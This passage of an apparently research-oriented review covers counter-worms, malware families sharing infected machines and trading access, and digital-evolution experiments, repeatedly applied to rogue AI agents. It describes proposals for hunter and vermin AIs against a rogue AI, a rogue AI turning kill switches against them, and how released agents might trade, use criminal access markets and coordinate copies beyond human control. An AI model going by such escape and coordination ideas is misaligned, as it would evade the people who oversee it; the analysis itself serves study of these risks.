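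Waiting to release the single predator until 1,000 machines are infected raises the virus's peak to about 1,860 machines and the number of leftover predators to about 2,570. Toyoizumi and Kara used a growth rate of 2 new infections an hour per infected machine for Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001. At that rate, a virus grows from 100 machines to 1,000 in about 70 minutes.

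They calculated that a well-designed predator could have held Code Red and its predators to about 2,000 machines in total. The result depends on having the predator ready on the day of the outbreak. Programmers did write a predator for Code Red, but someone has to study a worm before building a program to remove it, and by then a fast worm has run out of new machines to infect. The equations don't capture this, because they put no upper limit on the number of machines. In practice, a late predator can only remove the worm from machines that are already infected, which is roughly what Welchia did.

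In Toyoizumi and Kara's version, predators can stop multiplying but never disappear. In the standard biological version, which *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology* (2015) applies to computer security, predators also die. The two populations then rise and fall in turn, because predators disappear faster than they reproduce when the virus is scarce, which lets the surviving viruses spread again. A predator that depends on its prey therefore tends either to persist alongside it or to wipe it out and then die out itself. Such predator losses are realistic on household devices, given that half of Hajime's bots were gone within hours.

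Hajime and Welchia avoided this dependence by spreading to any vulnerable machine, infected or not. *Encounter-based worms* (2007) models predators of this kind, which multiply whenever they reach an unprotected machine. They can reach machines before the virus does, and they don't die out when it disappears. Toyoizumi and Kara rejected that approach because such a program could flood a network that had no virus. A programmer has to choose between a predator that stays rare when it isn't needed and one that protects machines before the virus arrives. Hajime's traffic suggests that the second kind puts a heavy burden on everyone else.

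### Whether anyone should release a counter-worm

Supporters' first argument is speed. *Using Predators to Combat Worms and Viruses* (2004) argues that central servers can't distribute patches fast enough during a large outbreak, and that adding enough servers to fix this would be impractical. A self-copying patch avoids this bottleneck because every machine it reaches can pass it on. Hajime grew by two thirds in about an hour, which shows that this can work even on cheap hardware.

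They also argue that such programs can reach devices that updates don't. Many people never install updates, and the owner of an old camera may not know that it needs any. Wifatch and Hajime reached tens of thousands of these devices without their owners' help.

People have argued against well-meant viruses since at least 1994, when the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev published *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* in response to colleagues who thought self-copying code could do useful work. The argument resumed in 2012, after a Japanese newspaper reported that the government was developing a virus to track down and disable attackers' programs. In *Why Japan's search-and-destroy cyber weapon could be a very bad idea*, Graham Cluley wrote that he wanted a say in what ran on his own computer, and that even a well-meant virus takes up memory and processor time and might have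 unexpected side effects on a critical system.

A piece published by Bitdefender, another security company, added that software that doesn't copy itself can do anything a virus can, with fewer problems. That argument is good for an office network, where an administrator can install the software, but much weaker for a forgotten camera. A counter-worm was considered in the first place because nobody was there to install software on such a device.

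Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure told SecurityWeek that he could hardly imagine anyone but a government creating a counter-worm, and that using one in the private sector would be completely unethical. He said his company would still detect and block it, because "a worm is a worm is a worm". A counter-worm would have to get past the same defences as the worms it hunts, so it would work best on the machines with the weakest defences. That could be an advantage, since those machines most need help. But security companies would also spend time studying and blocking a program meant to save them work.

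The record supports the opponents. Only Reaper could have finished its task, and it had just 28 machines to check and permission from the people who ran them. The other programs show that reaching neglected devices is possible but keeping them protected is much harder. Owners also could not check what a protector was for, so they had to rely on its author's good intentions. Nearly all of Hajime's bots adopted updates to its main component within about a day, so its author could have turned tens of thousands of protected devices into an attack botnet in that time. Others would have struggled to stop this, because Herwig and colleagues found no satisfactory way to shut down Hajime's command system without harming the public file-sharing network it used.

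### Proposals for AI that pursues rogue AI

The idea has returned with AI agents in place of worms. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do quickly and alone if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world. One of the three options is to release other AI systems against it. The other two are nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics and a shutdown of the global internet.

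Vermeer describes two kinds of these programs. "Digital vermin" would compete with a rogue AI by multiplying and using up the computing resources it needed, without having to find or delete anything. "Hunter/killer AI" would spread to the systems running the rogue AI and remove it, like a counter-worm that could adapt to its target. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative.

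The main difficulty is control. A hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to compete with it, and Vermeer suspects that it might be impossible for a hunter to be both strong enough to win and under human control. But its owners could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power, which might make up for the restrictions. A kill switch for the vermin would be desirable but might be optional, because the rogue AI could discover it and use it against them. Vermin without a kill switch would themselves be independently released agents, and people would have to find another way to get rid of them after the emergency.

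*The AI Kill Switch is Dead*, an essay by boldlygopod, proposes a less cautious version, in which an American response team would use "Hunter AIs" to patrol the internet for swarms of rogue agents and neutralise them. It describes these systems as loyal, which assumes away the problem that worries Vermeer most.

Other proposals keep defensive programs within their owners' networks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues for a "digital immune system" that learns what normal activity looks like and contains whatever departs from it. *Hephaestus* (2026) describes groups of defensive agents, spread across the networks they protect, that share what they learn about attacks and remain limited in number and subject to governance. An owner who installs such agents has consented to them and can remove them. However, they don't protect the neglected machines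 that Wifatch and Hajime spread to, and a rogue agent could retreat to those.

Even a defensive agent that its owner chose to run can become dangerous. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) reports an attack that turned popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against their users during defensive work. A company that discovers such an attack can disconnect its agent, but if a hunter were running on thousands of strangers' machines, most of the owners wouldn't know it was there.

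## How malware families share machines and trade

Many infected machines carry several malware families at once, even though some operators evict rivals to keep a machine to themselves. Some of this sharing is accidental. In other cases, one group has sold another access to its machines, and two rival developers reportedly agreed to combine their products. If AI agents could coexist similarly, rivalry would do less to limit their numbers, and a machine's owner might have to deal with several of them at once.

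### Viruses that infect other malware

A virus, in the strict sense, copies itself by attaching its code to other programs' files. It can infect a worm on the same computer this way, and the worm then carries it to other computers. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) describes how the virus Virtob infected Rimecud, a worm that stole passwords. Virtob's code ran first and then started the worm as usual. Each program took commands from its own control servers, so two operators could use one computer without knowing about each other.

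Bitdefender, which published Botezatu's article, found 40,000 such hybrids among 10 million infected files in January 2012, or 0.4%. Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) extrapolated that about 260,000 of the world's estimated 65 million malware samples were hybrids. Both figures count files rather than computers. Some viruses change their code with each infection and can turn one worm into many different files, so a few outbreaks might account for much of the 40,000.

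All the hybrids that Bitdefender had analysed arose by accident. The virus gains most, especially if it has no other way of reaching new computers, while the worm gains nothing obvious. The relationship is parasitism if the virus slows the worm down or attracts attention to it, and what ecologists would call commensalism if the virus benefits without affecting the worm. Eric Chien of the security company Symantec described the second case in Prince (2010), *Malware Infecting Other Malware Can Complicate Antivirus Detection*, saying that people who spread malware "don't mind letting another piece of malware piggyback" as long as they make money.

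Hybrids can cause trouble for antivirus programs, which often recognise a malicious file by its signature, a pattern that analysts have seen before. If the antivirus recognises the worm, it deletes the whole file, including the virus. If it recognises only the virus, it may try to remove the virus from the file, as it would from an infected word processor, and leave a working worm. Dmitry Bestuzhev of Kaspersky told Prince he had seen this with programs that steal banking passwords. Many antivirus products detected the hybrid because they recognised the virus, but few detected the banking program once the virus was gone. Botezatu adds that a repaired file occasionally differs from the original, so the worm's old signature may no longer match.

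Chien thought hybrids usually made no difference to detection, because removing the virus exposes the program underneath, which the antivirus can then remove too. That holds when the antivirus can already detect the program underneath, which it couldn't in Bestuzhev's cases.

The idea that hybrids do more damage has less support. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) reports that Bitdefender had no evidence of a hybrid being more destructive than the same two programs running separately on one computer. The idea that the virus spreads further is more plausible, since worms are better than viruses at moving between machines.

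### Paying for space on someone else's machines

Around 2010 a criminal could build a botnet by paying a pay-per-install service to put a program on a chosen number of machines. Many services left the infecting to affiliates and paid them for each machine. Some affiliates probably already ran botnets and sold installs on them for extra income.

For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) wrote programs that imitated the services' downloaders to receive the clients' malware without infecting anyone's computer. Between August 2010 and February 2011, they collected more than a million downloads from four services, which contained 9,153 different files. Of the 20 most common malware families of the time, 12 used pay-per-install services.

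A thousand installs cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, and as little as $7 or $8 in the cheapest countries. At those prices, an operator who lost a botnet of 10,000 American computers could replace it for $1,000 to $1,800. Caballero and colleagues therefore doubted that cleaning up a botnet would stop its operator for long. They recommended targeting the services, which were fewer than the malware families, and above all arresting the people who ran them.

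The services put several clients' programs on the same machine, and Caballero and colleagues never saw a service try to reserve a machine for a single client. Exclusive use would have been hard to sell because a service couldn't know what other malware was already on a machine, and a client couldn't easily check what else the service had installed. When the researchers ran one service's downloader under supervision, it brought in at least ten other programs in less than ten minutes, including downloaders from a competing service.

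Each additional program makes the owner more likely to notice something and clean the machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine earns its operator one cent a day and would last another 30 days. If a new program shortens that to 20 days, the operator loses ten cents and should accept any payment above that. But if four earlier clients were also each earning a cent a day there, they lose 40 cents in total, and the operator has no reason to consider their loss. Affiliates earned more when they installed more, so machines could easily end up with more malware than was good for the criminals as a group.

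### Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk

Emotet and TrickBot were both designed to steal financial information and could have been rivals, but Emotet's operators came to specialise in breaking into computers for others. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ryuk Ransomware Campaign* (2019) describes how criminals often used the two with Ryuk, a type of ransomware. Emotet arrived by email and spread to other computers on the victim's network. TrickBot then collected passwords and mapped the network, which helped the criminals judge how much the data was worth to its owner. Finally, they used Ryuk to encrypt the files and demand payment. Ryuk could not move through a network by itself, so it depended on the other two.

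The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security left open whether one actor or a group of actors was behind the process. If one organisation ran all three programs, they are an example of division of labour within a business and little evidence of trade between rivals. But according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), Emotet's operators sold access to other major criminal groups, and the operators of TrickBot and Ryuk were among those who benefited. Sophos' *Emotet takedown* lists ten malware families that routinely turned up on machines infected with Emotet, and with that many involved, a market is more likely than a single organisation.

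The order also mattered, because a ransom note alerts the owner and so ends the arrangement for everyone else using the machine. Until then, the earlier programs could work unnoticed for some time. SecureWorld quotes a British government advisory as saying that Ryuk often appeared days or even months after the first infection.

This cooperation was much worse for the owner than a fight between two cryptocurrency miners, which tends to leave only one. An infected email attachment could end with a whole organisation locked out of its files. Removing Ryuk might also leave Emotet and TrickBot in place, so the Canadian Centre told victims to search for all three.

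In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over Emotet's several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to servers under police control. Emotet's customers lost their supplier, but the takeover would not by itself have removed any malware they had already installed.

### The access trade in 2026

In 2026 the security company Group-IB described a marketplace run by a Brazilian group, Exilware, that works much like the older services. Exilware infects computers with its own malware, BraZetsu, and sells access to buyers, who can run their own programs on them remotely. The Hacker News' *BraZetsu Malware Turns Compromised Windows Hosts Into Criminal Marketplace Inventory* (2026) puts the opening deposit at about $5.80.

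Exilware seems to have far more information about the machines it sells than the services of 2010 did. BraZetsu labels machines by their possible uses, with separate labels for hospitals, industrial plants and company finance departments. Messages in BraZetsu's code suggest that an AI system on Exilware's server helps to pick out the most valuable machines. Better labels make sharing easier, because a seller can find different buyers for different uses of one machine.

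Access to company networks costs more. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the average price of basic access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to below $500 by the third quarter of 2026. Credentials that give control over a company's whole Windows network averaged about $8,000.

The security company ZeroFox counted about 620 public listings of such access in the first quarter of 2025 and 370 a year later. Its *2027 Threat Forecast* attributes the fall to sellers moving into private channels after the authorities closed several forums. That seems right, because ransomware groups claimed about 718 victims a month through October 2026, up from 573 in 2025. Some of those groups may also be buying less access and breaking in themselves. But the larger trend over the past decade has been towards trade. ZeroFox's *The Evolution of the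 Cybercrime-as-a-Service Market* (2026) concludes that criminals who once carried out whole intrusions themselves now mostly buy and sell specialised services.

### SpyEye and Zeus

Zeus and SpyEye were kits that their authors sold to other criminals for stealing banking passwords. Zeus was well established when SpyEye appeared with a "Zeus killer" feature, which its seller said could delete Zeus from infected machines. In February 2010, Hines's *More Signs of Impending Botnet War* reported that researchers were already comparing the contest to Netsky's fight with Mydoom. The feature was also good advertising. Finextra's *Mother of all mergers* says that it became a theme of SpyEye's promotional material and that one new SpyEye server was appearing for every two new Zeus servers.

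Other criminals dealt with both sides. In August 2010 Caballero and colleagues found that two of the four pay-per-install services they studied were distributing both Zeus and SpyEye. The services may have sent the two programs to different machines, but if both went to the same machine, one client was paying for an install that the other client's program might delete.

The rivalry between the authors ended that October. KrebsOnSecurity's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010) reproduced a forum message in which SpyEye's author, known as Harderman, wrote that he had received Zeus's source code for free and would now support its customers. Elsewhere he offered those customers 30% off SpyEye and promised to merge the two programs. Zeus's author had good reason to leave the business, because police were arresting people who had used Zeus. The FBI said the program had played a central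 part in thefts of more than $70 million from nearly 400 American organisations.

Most of this account comes from Harderman, who stood to gain from it, and Finextra reports that other fraudsters suspected it was propaganda. Stronger evidence came when the security company Seculert obtained a merged toolkit. Dark Reading's *Zeus-SpyEye Merger Advances* describes it as SpyEye at its core with features of Zeus added, including the ability to remove some security programs. Harderman therefore probably had Zeus's code, but the toolkit doesn't show whether Zeus's author gave it to him willingly.

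The merger was a deal between two sellers, and it did not require their customers to stop deleting each other's bots. The sellers may even have intended it to reduce the number of customers. Members of an exclusive forum wanted fewer criminals to be able to afford the kit, and Harderman said he might double the price.

### When sharing paid

Programs could share a machine most easily when they needed different things from it. Caballero and colleagues note that a program for sending spam needs little more than an internet address, while a fake antivirus program needs a victim who can read its warnings and pay. These two interfere little with each other, whereas two cryptocurrency miners would compete for the same processing power.

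Criminals could trade because they had specialised skills. Emotet's operators were good at getting into networks, and ransomware groups could earn more from a network than Emotet's operators had earned by stealing passwords. Ransomware groups could therefore pay more for access than it was worth to Emotet's operators, and both profited.

These criminals also had to keep each other honest without going to court. Pay-per-install services paid an affiliate only after the downloader had reported from the new machine that it had done its job. Exilware takes a deposit. When other criminals cracked SpyEye's copy protection, Harderman announced that the unauthorised version contained a backdoor that let him take control of any machine it infected, and he thanked the culprit for completing his botnet.

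Repeated dealings can also discourage cheating, since a seller who cheats a regular customer loses later sales. They seem to matter most when a lot of money is at stake. Pogorelec reports that sellers trade expensive access through private relationships and cheap access like bulk goods. In 2010, when an install cost a few cents, seven of the 20 malware families that Caballero and colleagues examined most closely came from more than one service, so their owners were evidently not tied to a single supplier.

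### Which of these conditions AI agents could meet

People made all of these bargains. They set the prices and decided whom to trust, and the malware carried out the terms. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* reported an attack in which a human operator still did part of the work and an AI agent running in a loop did the rest. These cases can suggest how independently released agents might trade without people, but they can't show that the agents would.

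Payment on delivery seems the easiest condition to meet, because software already confirmed installs and credited affiliates in 2010. Agents could run a similar system if they had money and could check what they received. Finding different uses for the same host would be harder, at least if each agent ran its own large model there, because they would then compete with each other as miners do.

Specialised skills may matter less to AI agents than they did to criminals, because a capable general-purpose model can attempt most stages of an attack itself. Two agents built on the same model also have roughly the same skills, but they could still trade if they held different resources, such as computing credit and access to a useful account.

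Repeated dealings are probably the hardest condition for agents to meet. Harderman's customers knew him by a name he had used for some time, and they could stop buying if he cheated them. An agent can make copies of itself that all claim the same name and remember the same past, so its trading partner might not know which copy had broken a promise or whether punishing one would affect the others. An agent that expects defenders to remove it within hours also has little to lose by cheating. Copies that shared earnings and a goal might behave more like one long-lived trader if they coordinated closely enough.

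Agents might avoid some of these problems by using markets that people run. The operators of a marketplace that sells access for a few dollars may be unable to tell whether a buyer is human, and may have little reason to care. They would settle disputes and exclude cheats, but the authorities could still arrest them.

Sharing can also happen by accident, without any of these conditions. The Virtob virus travelled with the Rimecud worm even though their authors had no agreement. Something similar could happen if an agent reused notes or software that another agent had left on a host and passed them on to its own copies.

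## What self-copying programs did when left to evolve

Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer. Researchers set the computer's rules, but nobody decides how the programs treat one another, whereas malware authors decided which rivals their programs would delete and whose access they would buy. Copying errors supply new behaviour, and a behaviour becomes common if programs with it leave more copies. In several of these systems, some programs soon came to live off others. Cooperation also evolved, but it needed more specific conditions.

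### Core War and Coreworld

The experiments grew out of Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which players write short programs, called warriors, that fight in the same simulated memory. The memory typically has 8,000 cells arranged in a circle, each containing one instruction, and the simulator executes one instruction for each warrior in turn (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Red Queen*). Any warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can win by writing an instruction that will stop its opponent if the opponent executes it. Some warriors scatter such instructions around the memory, and some search for the opponent first. Others copy themselves so that an opponent has to stop every copy.

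Core War programs made perfect copies, so they couldn't evolve. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues made a version called Coreworld, in which the copying command sometimes wrote a random instruction. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (Vostinar, Skocelas and colleagues, 2021) says that programs seldom survived these mutations, and that the damage often built up until the whole population died out. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) says that Rasmussen saw some interesting evolution, but that the programs were too unstable for scientific experiments.

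Much of the problem was Core War's language. Some versions appear to have only ten instructions, but most of these include numbers and a choice of ways to use them. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ecologist Thomas Ray calculated that this makes about 100 billion different instructions. In such a language, a random change to a program almost always breaks it.

### How Tierra worked

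Ray designed Tierra so that more programs would survive mutation. Its language had 32 instructions, none of which contained a number. A program found the next piece of code it needed by searching nearby memory for a short pattern instead of going to an exact address. The search could end in another program's code.

In Tierra, memory served as living space and processor time as energy. The memory could hold about 60,000 instructions. Each organism occupied a block of it, and other organisms could read and run the code in that block but couldn't overwrite it. The simulator gave the organisms short turns on the processor, one after another.

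Each run started with a single organism, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. It found its beginning and end, reserved a free block of the same length, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. It then released the offspring, which began taking its own turns. The first copy took 839 steps. To produce mutations, the simulator flipped one bit for roughly every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and flipped bits elsewhere in the memory at a lower rate.

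After about 400,000 steps, around 375 organisms filled the available memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper made room by removing the organism at the front of a queue. New organisms joined the back, and an organism moved towards the front when its instructions produced errors, so the oldest and most faulty organisms usually died first.

No organism in Tierra could delete another, so Mirai's kind of eviction couldn't evolve there. An organism could harm its neighbours only by using their code or processor time, or by filling the memory with its own offspring so that the reaper killed the neighbours sooner.

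### Parasites and the organisms that exploited them

A single altered bit produced a parasite. It changed a pattern in the 80-instruction ancestor so that the organism identified the start of its copying code as its own end. Its offspring therefore had only 45 instructions and no copying code. The offspring couldn't reproduce on its own, but if an ancestor was close enough, it found and ran the ancestor's copying code. It was also quicker to copy because it was shorter.

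These parasites did their hosts little direct harm, because they ran the host's code on their own processor time and left it intact. Vostinar and colleagues compare them to brood parasites, since the damage came from the parasites' offspring taking up space that the host's offspring needed. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could no longer find copying code. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper removed them and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in turn, as predator and prey populations do.

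Parasite-resistant organisms of 79 instructions then appeared. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and soon died out. Resistant organisms dominated some runs for long periods, until a direct descendant of that parasite, 51 instructions long, got past their resistance. Ray tested fourteen other 51-instruction parasites, and none of them could get past it.

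A more damaging type was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. Ray called it a hyper-parasite because it exploited parasites. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. In *Ecological Evolution* (1996), Ray named code and processor time as the two resources that digital organisms evolved to take from each other. The early parasites took only code, but hyper-parasites took processor time, which their victims could then no longer use, and drove the parasites to extinction.

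The surviving organisms were close relatives, and some came to depend on each other. Those that did were 61 instructions long and could reproduce only beside a similar organism. When one searched for its own beginning, it found its neighbour's tail instead, and the program ran on from there into the right place. Ray regarded this as social behaviour. It probably spread because it let the organisms be shorter, which suggests the cooperation was a side effect of shrinking. Cheaters 27 instructions long eventually settled between the cooperating organisms and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next.

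That whole sequence took about a billion steps. Each defence lasted only until a program appeared that could get past it, as with Netsky and the new versions of Mydoom. The cooperating group was open to cheating because it couldn't check who its neighbours were. Criminals dealt with the same problem through deposits and payment on delivery, which a program of 61 instructions can't arrange.

### What parasites did to Tierra's other organisms

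Ray also ran contests without mutation to see which organisms could live together. Organisms of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle. Organisms of 93 instructions lost to the shorter type after about six million steps. An organism of 89 instructions disappeared in under a million steps because it needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself. Competition for space therefore eliminated a rival only when the difference in efficiency was large enough, and closely matched rivals could share the memory indefinitely.

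More types of organism survived one such contest when Ray added a parasite. He started with twenty types of different lengths, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million steps. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite included, sixteen types remained, counting the parasite. Vostinar and colleagues point out that he didn't investigate why. A single comparison is also too little to establish a general effect.

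Mutualism between different types of organism never evolved in Tierra without help. Ray showed it was possible by splitting the ancestor into two partly overlapping organisms, of 46 and 64 instructions, each with only some of the code needed for copying. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable pair. Such a partnership may not have evolved on its own because it required two suitable organisms to appear close together, whereas a single mutation could produce a parasite.

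### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 as a tool for controlled experiments. Researchers can run many populations that differ in only one respect, and stop or repeat any run. Researchers added parasites to Avida much later, and wrote the first ones themselves.

In the experiments with parasites, a host must calculate at least one of nine logical functions to get the resource it needs to reproduce. A parasite can infect a host only if the two share at least one function. It then takes 80% of the host's processor time. A host can escape by switching to a function the parasite lacks, but a mutation may later give the parasite that function too.

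Zaman (2014), in *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. He measured diversity with the Shannon index, which rises when there are more types and when their numbers are more even. The index was 1.78 higher in populations whose parasites survived than in populations without parasites, which is equivalent to having about six times as many equally common types. This result agrees with Ray's single comparison and is much better evidence.

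Part of the effect didn't depend on new mutations. When Zaman stopped all mutation halfway through, the populations with parasites remained more diverse than those without. The difference was 1.15 on the same index, equivalent to having about three times as many equally common types. One likely reason is that parasites do best against the most common type of host, which gives rarer types an advantage. Another is that resistance might have drawbacks, so that resistant hosts do better when there are many parasites and worse when there are few. Zaman did not settle how much each contributed.

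When parasites took all of a host's processor time, they killed it, and both populations went through large cycles. When they took half, the two populations became stable and coexisted.

A second set of experiments, reported in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), measured a host's complexity by how many basic operations its hardest function required, from one to five. Although hosts got no extra reward for harder functions, the hardest one evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

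Hosts couldn't escape the parasites by alternating between two easy functions, because many parasites could calculate four or five, including ones that most hosts had already abandoned. Zaman and colleagues call this the parasite population's "memory". Hosts eventually ran out of easy functions that no parasite could match, and only harder ones still offered protection.

In some runs, the researchers then removed the parasites halfway through. These hosts ended up less complex than hosts that had parasites to the end, but more complex than hosts that had never had any. In two other sets of runs, the researchers kept the parasites but stopped them from responding to the hosts, either by holding the mix of parasites fixed at its halfway state or by replaying the changes that parasites had gone through in an earlier run. In both cases, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites,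 but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond.

Hosts drove the replayed parasites to extinction in 30 of 50 populations, compared with 12 of 50 when both sides could evolve. Parasites held in a fixed mix died out least often, in 3 of 49 populations. In a final test, Zaman and colleagues kept only one host and one parasite in each of 50 rounds of defence and counter-defence. These hosts were no more complex than hosts that had never met a parasite. The pressure towards complexity therefore came from a varied population of opponents that kept adapting.

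Parasites also made their hosts easier to change. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. An operator who attacked a population of programs to weaken it might similarly reduce its numbers at first but leave survivors that adapt more easily. Results from digital organisms can't establish how likely this is for AI agents.

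### How readily parasites arise

Avida can't show how easily parasites arise, because researchers wrote its first ones. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) used a system called Stringmol, in which nobody supplies the parasites. Each program attaches to a neighbour and copies it rather than itself, so a population survives only if enough programs copy others. If a program loses its copying code, its neighbours can still copy it, and they do so faster because it is shorter.

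Such parasites appeared almost at once. Twelve of the 20 populations died out because parasites multiplied until too few programs were left to do the copying. The other eight lasted the full two million time steps, helped by being on a grid where programs could attach only to their neighbors. Parasites that destroyed the copiers in one area then died out there, and copiers from elsewhere could move back in. In earlier experiments without a grid, parasites rapidly drove the populations to extinction.

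The surviving copiers became slower. Before copying a neighbour, many of them rewrote their own code without changing it. This took the same time whatever the neighbour's length, so parasites gained less from being short. Later copiers also ran part of the neighbour's code and copied the neighbour only if that code handed control back in the right way. A parasite needed more code to pass these checks, so it lost much of its speed advantage.

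In the population that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, parasites were at one point involved in only 323 of 5,671 reactions, or about 6%. With so few parasites, the checks brought little benefit, simpler copiers became common, and parasites returned. The new parasites usually came from mutated copiers rather than earlier parasites, so they inherited code that could pass the copiers' checks. Copies of one AI model would have the same weakness if they trusted each other for being alike, because an altered copy could still pass for a trustworthy one.

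*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* argues more generally that populations of replicators can't remain free of parasites for long. One of its reviewers, Eric van Nimwegen, agreed that it is very hard to keep a population stably free of parasites, but objected that the argument was not close to a mathematical proof. The experiments support his more cautious claim. Parasites arose quickly in both Tierra and Stringmol, but both systems allowed a program without copying code to benefit from another program's.

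### Cooperation among programs with no memory

Some later systems produced the mutualism that Tierra lacked. Vostinar and colleagues describe one from 2002 in which organisms released the resources they couldn't digest. Neighbours with different diets came to rely on each other's waste, and more types survived than in a version where the waste was random, but there were fewer organisms in total, probably because each needed a partner. Starting conditions could also matter. In a 2019 system that allowed anything from parasitism to mutualism, pairs that began as enemies didn't become partners, even when the guest's offspring always stayed with the host's.

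In *Tapes Together Strong* (September 2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues asked whether programs would stop robbing each other if they chose partners at random and couldn't remember past encounters. Theories of cooperation usually predict that they wouldn't, because a program that can't recognise a past partner can't return a favour or punish a theft.

Jha and colleagues began with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes. None could copy itself at first. In every round the simulator gave each program 24 units of energy and joined it to a partner, so that the two shared one memory and could rewrite each other's code. Each instruction used one unit. A program's chance of executing the next instruction was proportional to its share of the pair's energy. At the end of the round the simulator separated the two, and they kept their remaining energy, up to 255 units.

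A program reproduced by overwriting its partner with its own code, which took as few as 11 instructions. It could also execute an instruction that stole energy from the partner, but it received only 80% of what the partner lost. Suppose that both programs spend 11 units of energy on copying and that a theft takes 10 units. The formula that Jha and colleagues use then gives the following changes in the first program's energy.

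| First program | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Steals | +21 | +11 |

The first program gains more by stealing, whatever its partner does. But if both steal, each ends up with 11 units instead of 13. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by exploiting the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had.

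Copying loops emerged from the random bytes. Stealing fell to low levels in every version of this first experiment, including one in which programs could set how much they stole. Jha and colleagues attribute the decline to the energy that theft destroyed. Pairs that stole from each other ran slowly and were more likely to suffer a harmful mutation before they finished copying. Programs that didn't steal built up energy over several rounds and could then act faster than a partner with less. In one recorded case, such a program stopped a stealing program partway through its work and overwrote it.

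That case shows how limited the cooperation was. Programs that Jha and colleagues call cooperative still reproduced by replacing their partners with copies of themselves, though they avoided wasting the partner's energy. This may partly have been in their own interest, because a program that robbed its partner just before replacing it would have left its own offspring poorer.

A simpler explanation was that constant mutation kept breaking the stealing code. The researchers tested this by switching mutation off and adding thieves to a random population, and thieves still remained a minority. When the amount taken in each theft rose from 16 units to 32, the thieves' share of the population dropped sharply, apparently because thieves used up the pair's energy before they could finish copying.

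The other explanation was that theft yielded too little. When Jha and colleagues varied its efficiency from 25% to 95% and made the stealing instruction easier to evolve, the average share of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%. The share varied more with the amount stolen. It was 31% at 16 units, about 8% at 24 and 30% at 64, the largest amount they tried. The 30% figure fits poorly with the idea that big thefts starve the thief. Something does seem to suppress theft, but the cause is less clear than the first experiment suggested, and up to a third of programs still stole.

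In a simpler model, the timing of reproduction determines whether cooperators or exploiters take over. Each program either always cooperates or always exploits, and of two programs, the one with more energy is more likely to copy itself. If the model compares their energy after they interact, exploiters take over, because the energy they have just taken counts in the comparison. If it compares their energy before they interact, cooperators take over. Cooperators also take over if copying comes before the interaction, because each pair then consists of two programs of the same kind.

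Jha and colleagues then let the timing evolve along with the social strategy. Cooperators took over when mutual exploitation destroyed energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share even when mutual exploitation increased it. Cooperation therefore depended on programs being able to evolve when and how they copied themselves, and not only on theft being wasteful.

The result matters for AI agents because repeated dealings between recognisable partners seemed the hardest condition for them to meet, and these programs held back from stealing from strangers without such dealings. The programs didn't remember their partners, but their past still affected them because they carried their energy from one round to the next. A program that had wasted energy would be slower at its next meeting.

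Theft may also yield more on real hosts than it did in this model. A cryptocurrency miner that evicts another can use nearly all the processing power its rival had been using. Jha and colleagues left out the case where a thief gains everything its victim loses, because that removes the dilemma and turns the contest into plain competition. But plain competition might better describe two AI agents on one server.

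When the energy supply varied from place to place, populations with random partners remained simple and poor. Populations whose programs met only their four neighbours did much better. Efficient programs arose where energy was plentiful and later spread to areas with less. The hosts that AI agents might use vary widely, from cheap television boxes to large servers, so cooperation between random strangers seems least likely to carry over to them. Groups of related agents on neighbouring machines more closely resemble the populations that succeeded.

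The last experiments made programs earn most of their energy by doing sums. A program could add its own input to a fixed number, or add it to its partner's input, which took more work. If both programs chose the solo sum, each earned five times the basic allowance. If both chose the joint sum, each earned six times. If only one chose the joint sum, it earned twice the allowance and its partner seven times. The programs came to favour the joint sum, even though the solo sum earned a program more whatever its partner chose. Stealing rose as their code became more complex, then declined. The programs solved fewer sums when free energy was more plentiful, so scarcity in this system encouraged work instead of simply leading to more theft.

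### Core War programs written by a language model

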